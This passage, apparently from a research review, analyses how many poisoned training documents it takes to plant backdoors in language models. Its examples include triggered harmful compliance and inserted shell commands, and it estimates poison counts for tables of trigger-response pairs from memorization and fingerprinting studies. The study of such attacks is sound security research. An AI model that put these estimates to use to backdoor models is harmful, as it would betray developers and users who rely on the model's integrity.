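The next table compares the studies. Its payload bits are rough estimates of the information in each payload that a pretrained model doesn't already have. The command used by Pallakonda and colleagues has about 80 characters. Random printable characters of that length would take about 530 bits, but most of the command is standard shell syntax, so the true figure is probably much lower. For Hu and colleagues, most of the information is in the web address, and 20 arbitrary letters would take 94 bits.

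| Study and behavior | Payload bits | Precision of the condition | Poison count | Success criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, gibberish | A few | Phrase present or absent | More than 100, at most 250 documents | Perplexity rises by 50 |
| Souly and colleagues, German in GPT-3.5-turbo | Under 7 | Phrase present or absent | 50 to 90 | Over 80% of triggered prompts |
| Souly and colleagues, harmful compliance in Llama | A few | Phrase present or absent, with matched refusals | 100 gave 96% in one model | Harmful request answered |
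| *The 'Sure' Trap*, one-word reply | A few | Word present or absent, with matched refusals | About 50 | Nearly all triggered requests |
| Pallakonda and colleagues, extra command | At most 530 | One year out of seven, same requests | None below 750, common from about 1,000 | At least 90% of triggered requests |
| Hu and colleagues, command after a rare string | Perhaps 100 | One fixed string | 2,500 documents gave 1.4%, about 500,000 gave 10.5% | At least one of 32 attempts |
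| Hu and colleagues, command after a file path | Perhaps 100 | Any path with a certain name | 250 documents gave 0%, about 500,000 gave 92.7% | At least one of 32 attempts |

The two fixed commands have the longest payloads and took the most poisoned examples. But the longer of the two worked better with fewer examples. Pallakonda and colleagues used the longer command, and their attack often succeeded, though not reliably, from about 1,000 examples. Hu and colleagues used the shorter one and had a 1.4% success rate from 2,500 documents. Across their experiments, the success rate ranged from 0% to 93% with the same payload.

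Theory also gives little reason to expect a longer string to need many more examples, because every poisoned example contains the whole string. A moderate effect remains possible, since none of these studies varied the payload's length while keeping everything else the same. The sweep gives only a loose upper limit on how many examples the longer command needs. With 795 clean examples, some models ran the command on nearly every request, so somewhat more than 750 examples were enough to teach the payload by itself, but no run shows whether 100 would have been enough.

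The condition is the better explanation for the high count in the sweep. Souly and colleagues and *The 'Sure' Trap* also used untriggered counterparts in fine-tuning, but their models could distinguish triggered from untriggered requests by an added word or phrase. Pallakonda and colleagues' models had to distinguish them by the year in the system message. Missing the year would be enough to explain every failed run below 750 poisoned examples, even if the model had learned the command exactly. The eightfold increase for near-miss triggers suggests that having to learn such a fine distinction can account for much of a gap between about 100 and 1,000 examples.

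Later training can't explain the count in the sweep, because there was none. The researchers tested each model directly after the poisoned fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning on ordinary answers that work against the payload could explain more of Hu and colleagues' weak results. About half of their main fine-tuning examples involve commands or code, and five passes over them give the model more than 300,000 demonstrations of ordinary answers to the sort of request that should set off the backdoor. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the gibberish payload survived chatbot training, but that training did not work against it in this way.

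The measurements at each stage neither confirm nor exclude this. For the largest model with the rare string, average success was 0.4% after pretraining, 13.1% after the first fine-tuning stage, 13.8% after preference training and 10.5% at the end. The last two stages therefore did little to weaken the backdoor. Before the first stage, the model had not learned the conversation format used in the test, so the rise in that stage doesn't mean that fine-tuning strengthened the backdoor. The model may have already learned the rule but been unable to follow it in that format. Fine-tuning could then have erased part of the backdoor while making the rest visible, and the overall figure would still have gone up. A test in plain prose right after pretraining would show how much the model had learned by then.

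Differences in training setup don't explain the sweep's results well. Souly and colleagues suggest that a backdoor needs a certain number of updates on poisoned data. If so, packing many poisoned examples into each batch would raise the number of examples needed. But a run with 500 poisoned and 3,181 clean examples makes about 230 updates, nearly all of them on batches that contain some poison, while Souly and colleagues' Llama model reached 96% after about 31 updates. The models in the sweep therefore failed despite having plenty of updates. The setup may still account for some of the gap, because the learning rates also differed and Pallakonda and colleagues trained only a small add-on to the model.

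In Hu and colleagues' experiments, the setup mattered much more. The file-path trigger's success depended heavily on the model's size and on whether the poisoned documents were prose or sample conversations. Neither factor changes the payload or the condition, so the number of poisoned documents needed for one version of this attack is a poor predictor of the number needed for another.

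## What happens when the behavior is a list of unrelated facts?

In the attacks described so far, one poisoned example could show the model the whole behavior. When the behavior is a table of K arbitrary trigger-response pairs, each pair needs its own examples, so the number of poisoned examples must grow with K.

### A formula for lists

Suppose the model must see each pair r times to learn it, and each poisoned document has room for j pairs. The table then needs K × r presentations, and k documents provide kj of them, so

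$$k \ge \frac{K \cdot r}{j}$$

The attacker needs 10,000 documents to teach the model a table of 1,000 pairs if each pair must appear 100 times and each document contains 10 pairs. These numbers are illustrative, not measured.

Under the counting bound, all the answers would fit in a single document. The other 9,999 documents are needed because the model learns through repetition, so the result depends heavily on r, the number of repetitions. The number of pairs per document, j, matters less than the formula suggests, because a document with more pairs is also longer. If each pair takes 30 tokens, the table takes 3 million poisoned tokens for any j, about seven times as many as in the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used.

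If the developer trains on the same data several times, each document counts once per pass, so the attacker needs proportionally fewer poisoned documents. A pair needs more than r exposures if the clean data already answers its question, because the false answer has to outweigh the true one, as in the memorization case of the lethal dose conjecture.

The formula applies only when no rule connects the pairs. *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (2026) makes the same distinction between rules, which transfer to new cases, and "atomic" facts. A model can learn a rule from a tiny fraction of the possible cases. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025), a model with 70 million parameters learned to find the largest of 30 numbers with 60% accuracy from fewer than 3,500 different examples, although the task has 10⁶⁰ possible inputs.

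### How many exposures does a fact need?

The best-known figures come from Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), who invented biographies for between 10,000 and 10 million people, choosing each person's birth date, birth city, university, major and employer at random. Each biography contains about 47.6 bits, not counting the name. They trained models of 1 million to 500 million parameters only on these biographies, rewording the sentences each time a person came up. The models stored an estimated 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures to each person, but only about 1 bit per parameter after 100.

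These results measure how much a model can hold when its training data contains about as many facts as it can store. They don't imply that a fact needs 100 or 1,000 exposures. The 1,000-pair table is far below the model's capacity, so a capacity figure alone is little help in estimating r.

Estimates of the limit also depend on how researchers measure it. Morris and colleagues got their figure of about 3.6 by training models on larger and larger sets of random strings until the amount memorized stopped growing. Their estimates for individual models, which had 80,000 to 7 million parameters, ranged from 2.9 to 4.2. Doubling the precision of each stored weight raised the average only from 3.5 to 3.8. But *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used the same method with random labels and got 0.78.

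*The Cost of Compression* (2026) shows that a model can no longer recall unrelated facts without error once its memory per fact falls below the logarithm of the number of possible answers. With 1,000 possible answers, that is about 10 bits per fact. Even at 0.78 bits per parameter, the lowest of the figures above, a seven-billion-parameter model would reach this limit only at around 550 million facts.

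Experiments that add a few new facts to ordinary text are more informative about r. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) tested 360-million-parameter models with multiple-choice questions about invented facts inserted into their pretraining data. Accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of exposures. Most of the gain came in the first 300 exposures, and accuracy leveled off at around 1,000. *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) reports a similar curve for repeated book excerpts in models that learn to predict the next token. A logarithmic curve has no sharp threshold, so r depends on how reliably the attacker wants each pair to work.

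Larger models can need far fewer exposures. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) found that the rarer a sequence was in the training data, the fewer presentations the models needed to memorize it. For 12-layer models, the number fell as the 0.7 power of the sequence's frequency rank, so the 1,000th most common sequence took about a fifth as many presentations as the 100th. The largest model, with 57 million parameters, learned some new sequences from a single presentation. By the time a model has seen a rare sequence several times, it has usually trained on many others, and that training may help it memorize new ones faster. If so, r could fall as the table gets longer, and the poison count would grow more slowly than K.

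The wording of the trigger matters too. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) compares teaching facts through one repeated sentence with teaching them through varied examples, using models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Models trained on the repeated sentence often gave approximately correct answers to new questions about the fact, but their accuracy was 26 to 28 percentage points lower under strict grading. Varied examples made the facts easier to use. Repetition may therefore be enough if the trigger is one exact string, but the attacker probably needs examples with varied wording if users can ask the question in many ways.

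### When more exposures don't help

The formula treats r as a number the attacker can reach by adding documents. Gu and colleagues found a case where the number of exposures hardly mattered. They trained a 70-million-parameter model on 32 billion tokens, mixing 320,000 invented biographies, similar to those of Allen-Zhu and Li, with educational web pages. They varied the share of tokens that came from biographies. Each figure below is the average of three runs. Guessing gives 0.4%.

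| Biographies' share of the training data | Facts recalled correctly |
|---|---|
| 10% to 20% | 0.4% |
| 25% | 0.8% |
| 30% | 7.3% |
| 35% | 27.5% |
| 40% | 40.4% |
| 45% | 58.1% |

When biographies made up 45% of the training data, the model saw each one about 450 times. When Gu and colleagues kept the share at 20% and trained for 16 times as long, the model saw each biography about 3,000 times and still learned almost nothing.

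They also measured how long training took to reach a given accuracy. For shares above 40%, halving the share roughly doubled the number of training steps, so the model needed about the same number of exposures each time. Below 40%, the number of steps rose much faster. At 25%, it was more than twice what an exponential curve fitted to the higher shares predicted. So when the facts were rare, the outcome depended on their share rather than on the number of exposures.

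Their explanation is that facts and web text compete for the model's limited capacity. Suppose training puts each bit of capacity where it reduces the average loss the most. A bit stored about a fact saves one bit whenever the fact comes up. If the fact accounts for a share f of everything the model has to predict, storing that bit lowers the average loss by f. The alternative is to use the bit for web text, where there is always more to learn but each additional bit helps less than the one before. If the loss on web text falls with capacity M as C + A/M^α, one more bit lowers it by αA/M^(α+1). When facts are a small part of the data, the model therefore learns a fact only if

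$$f > \frac{\alpha A}{M^{\alpha+1}}$$

All the biographies were equally common, so they passed this threshold together, which explains the sudden rise. A model with enough capacity to store every biography can still learn none of them, because each bit of that capacity is more useful for learning other data.

A further test supports the view that recall depends on how often each fact appears, not on the whole set's share of the training data. When biographies made up 20% of the data, a 410-million-parameter model recalled 40% of the facts from a set of 720,000 biographies, but only 1% from a set of 800,000. The larger set made each biography 10% rarer, which pushed them all below the threshold. With the full 1.28 million biographies, a 30% share was too low and a 40% share was enough, which puts the threshold at about the same frequency per biography.

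The minimum frequency also falls as model size grows, as expected from the argument. Gu and colleagues used the loss on web text to predict that it would be inversely proportional to model size raised to the power 1.28, and they measured an exponent of 1.15. At the measured exponent, a model ten times as large could learn facts about 14 times as rare.

### Turning the threshold into a poison count

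This brings back the fraction that classical theory used. Let T be the number of tokens in the training data and φ the lowest frequency, in appearances per token, at which the model learns a fact. Each pair must then appear at least φT times as well as at least r times, so

$$k \ge \frac{K}{j}\,\max(r,\ \varphi T)$$

The number of documents doesn't depend on the amount of clean data as long as r is the larger of the two. Once φT is larger, the attacker needs twice as many documents when the training data doubles. (The real transition is more gradual, because the necessary number of exposures already climbs steeply near the threshold.)

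We can make a rough estimate of φ. A biography has about 100 tokens, so the threshold for the 410-million-parameter model was about one appearance per 380 million tokens. Scaling this with the measured exponent gives the figures below. The last row is for a recent model that Morris and colleagues mention, which has 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Appearances needed to reach the threshold |
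|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 20 | About 20 |
| 8 billion | 160 billion | 20 | About 14 |
| 8 billion | 15 trillion | About 1,900 | About 1,300 |

The estimate for 8 billion parameters is extrapolated from a model a twentieth of that size. Comparing the thresholds of the 70-million and 410-million-parameter models directly gives an exponent of only about 0.7, which would make the figures for the 8-billion-parameter model nearly four times as high.

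Still, the table suggests how a frequency threshold could exist without showing up in the pretraining experiments of Souly and colleagues, which used 10 to 40 tokens per parameter. In that range, the threshold is a few dozen appearances, fewer than the 100 to 250 documents that the gibberish backdoor already needed. When data and parameters grow together, the required number of appearances falls slightly, because φ shrinks a little faster than T grows.

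A model trained on far more tokens per parameter could need more exposures per pair. At 1,300 exposures per pair, the illustrative table would take 130,000 documents instead of 10,000. The argument also applies to a single fixed string, because storing the string takes as many bits as it saves each time the string appears. By this estimate, even one string would need about 1,300 documents. This prediction comes from a theory about facts, and the experiments with gibberish don't test it.

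*Hubble* (2025) gives more direct evidence that dilution matters. It inserted book passages, biographies and test questions into the pretraining data of models with 1 and 8 billion parameters, trained on either 100 or 500 billion tokens. The models memorized the same inserted text less well in the larger corpus, so the number of times the text appeared didn't alone determine the result. But the models forgot inserted text when they stopped seeing it, so longer gaps between appearances could explain the effect of the larger corpus without any competition for capacity.

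The evidence from Gu and colleagues is also weaker for large models. They saw similar jumps in models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, but trained those models on only 2 billion and 1 billion tokens, respectively. In such short runs, a higher share also means more exposures, and they did not train these models for longer at a low share to separate the two effects.

### Do facts behave like backdoors?

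An invented person's birth date has the same form as a backdoor, even if it wouldn't normally be called one. The invented name appears nowhere else, so it works like a rare trigger, and the randomly chosen date works like an arbitrary payload. The training loss is the same in both cases, so the argument that K unrelated pairs need at least K separate pieces of evidence fully applies to birth dates.

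The value of r may not carry over to backdoors. A model has no settled answer to a question about an invented person, but it usually has a strong normal response to an ordinary request that contains a trigger. The poisoned examples have to overcome that response, which could take more exposures.

A backdoor can also have an advantage over scattered facts if one trigger switches on the whole table, because the trigger then marks every poisoned document as belonging to the same group. Allen-Zhu and Li tested this kind of marker. They first diluted their biographies with "junk" biographies of 100 million other people, each of whom appeared too rarely for the model to learn, until the junk made up seven eighths of the tokens.

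| Exposures per useful biography | Loss of capacity without a marker | Loss of capacity with a marker |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20-fold | 2-fold |
| 300 | 3-fold | None |
| 1,000 | 1.3-fold | – |

The baseline is 100 exposures with no junk. The marker was a single special token at the start of every useful biography. When the junk instead repeated the biographies of just 1,000 people, it did no harm even without a marker.

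Competition for capacity can't easily explain these results. Each person in the junk appeared far less often than each useful person, so a model making the best use of its capacity would have stored the useful biographies first. The marker also didn't make any fact more frequent. The difficulty seems to lie in training itself, perhaps because training can't favor the text worth memorizing until something identifies it. A table whose entries share a trigger might therefore need fewer exposures than ordinary facts at the same frequency. Ordinary web text is more learnable than the first kind of junk and less repetitive than the second, so we can't infer from these experiments how much a trigger would help in a real corpus.

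### Thousands of pairs in one model

Backdoor experiments rarely involve anything like a list of unrelated facts. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) trained models with eight backdoors, each with its own trigger and behavior. Fingerprinting experiments use many more triggers, each with its own response. A fingerprint is a secret question-and-answer pair that a model's owner plants in the model to prove later that a copy is theirs. *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (Nasery, Hayase et al., 2025) notes that the technique grew out of backdoor attacks. The owner fine-tunes the model on many pairs, each made up of a "key", which acts as the trigger, and a response.

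Researchers planted 24,576 key-response pairs in Llama-3.1-8B without a significant drop in its scores on standard benchmarks. In the main experiments, each key had 16 tokens and each response had one. An 8-billion-parameter model can therefore hold a table about 25 times as long as the one in the example and still work normally.

The responses were only partly arbitrary, however. To choose each one, Nasery and colleagues ranked tokens by their probability after the key under the original model, set aside the top ones that together had 80% of the probability, and picked one of the next three at random. This gives an unusual but sensible continuation. Given the original model, specifying one of three tokens takes only about 1.6 bits, whereas specifying a random token from Llama's vocabulary of about 128,000 takes 17. The 24,576 responses together therefore contain about 39,000 bits of free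 choice, four times as many as the answers in the table of 1,000 pairs.

Arbitrary responses to ordinary English keys did much more damage, and the model's scores fell noticeably after 256 pairs. The results below are for 1,024 pairs. "Protected" training mixes in ordinary text and pulls the weights back toward the original model at each step.

| Response | Protected training | Benchmark score | Pairs that survived later fine-tuning |
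|---|---|---|---|
| Random | No | 43.5 | 39.8% |
| Random | Yes | 55.8 | 8.9% |
| Unusual but sensible | No | 58.0 | 97.1% |
| Unusual but sensible | Yes | 61.1 | 77% |

The damage seems to come from teaching the model to give absurd continuations to ordinary sentences, rather than from the extra bits in a random response. This training also seems to affect how the model handles similar sentences. When the keys were also strings of random tokens, Nasery and colleagues could add many pairs with random responses without hurting the model. Those responses had just as many bits, but the keys no longer resembled anything a user would write. Overlap with ordinary text mattered in the same way for the linear classifiers discussed earlier.

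Fingerprinting also gives a low figure for r. The researchers trained for at most 40 passes over the pairs and usually stopped after a few, once the loss was close to zero. Each pass used all the pairs in a single update. A few updates could store thousands of pairs, so the number of updates doesn't have to grow with K even though the number of examples does. This fits Souly and colleagues' suggestion that a backdoor needs a certain number of sequential updates on poisoned data.

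An attacker who can only add documents to someone else's corpus can't count on such a low figure. A model's owner chooses the training procedure and can fill most of the training data with the pairs, whereas a poisoned table would be a tiny share of the pretraining data. The fingerprinting results show that a large table fits in a model and that a few exposures can be enough under favorable conditions. They don't measure r under heavy dilution, where the results of Gu and colleagues suggest it could be much higher.

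Long tables are also harder to preserve. After ordinary fine-tuning on a set of instructions, more than 60% of 8,192 pairs survived, or about 5,000. As the number of pairs grew, the share that survived fell, though the total still rose. Nasery and colleagues found that with more pairs, the model gave each planted response a lower probability even before this fine-tuning, so more of them were close to being forgotten. If that also holds for poisoned data, an attacker who needs the whole table to survive later training would have to increase r as K grows, and the poison count would rise faster than K.
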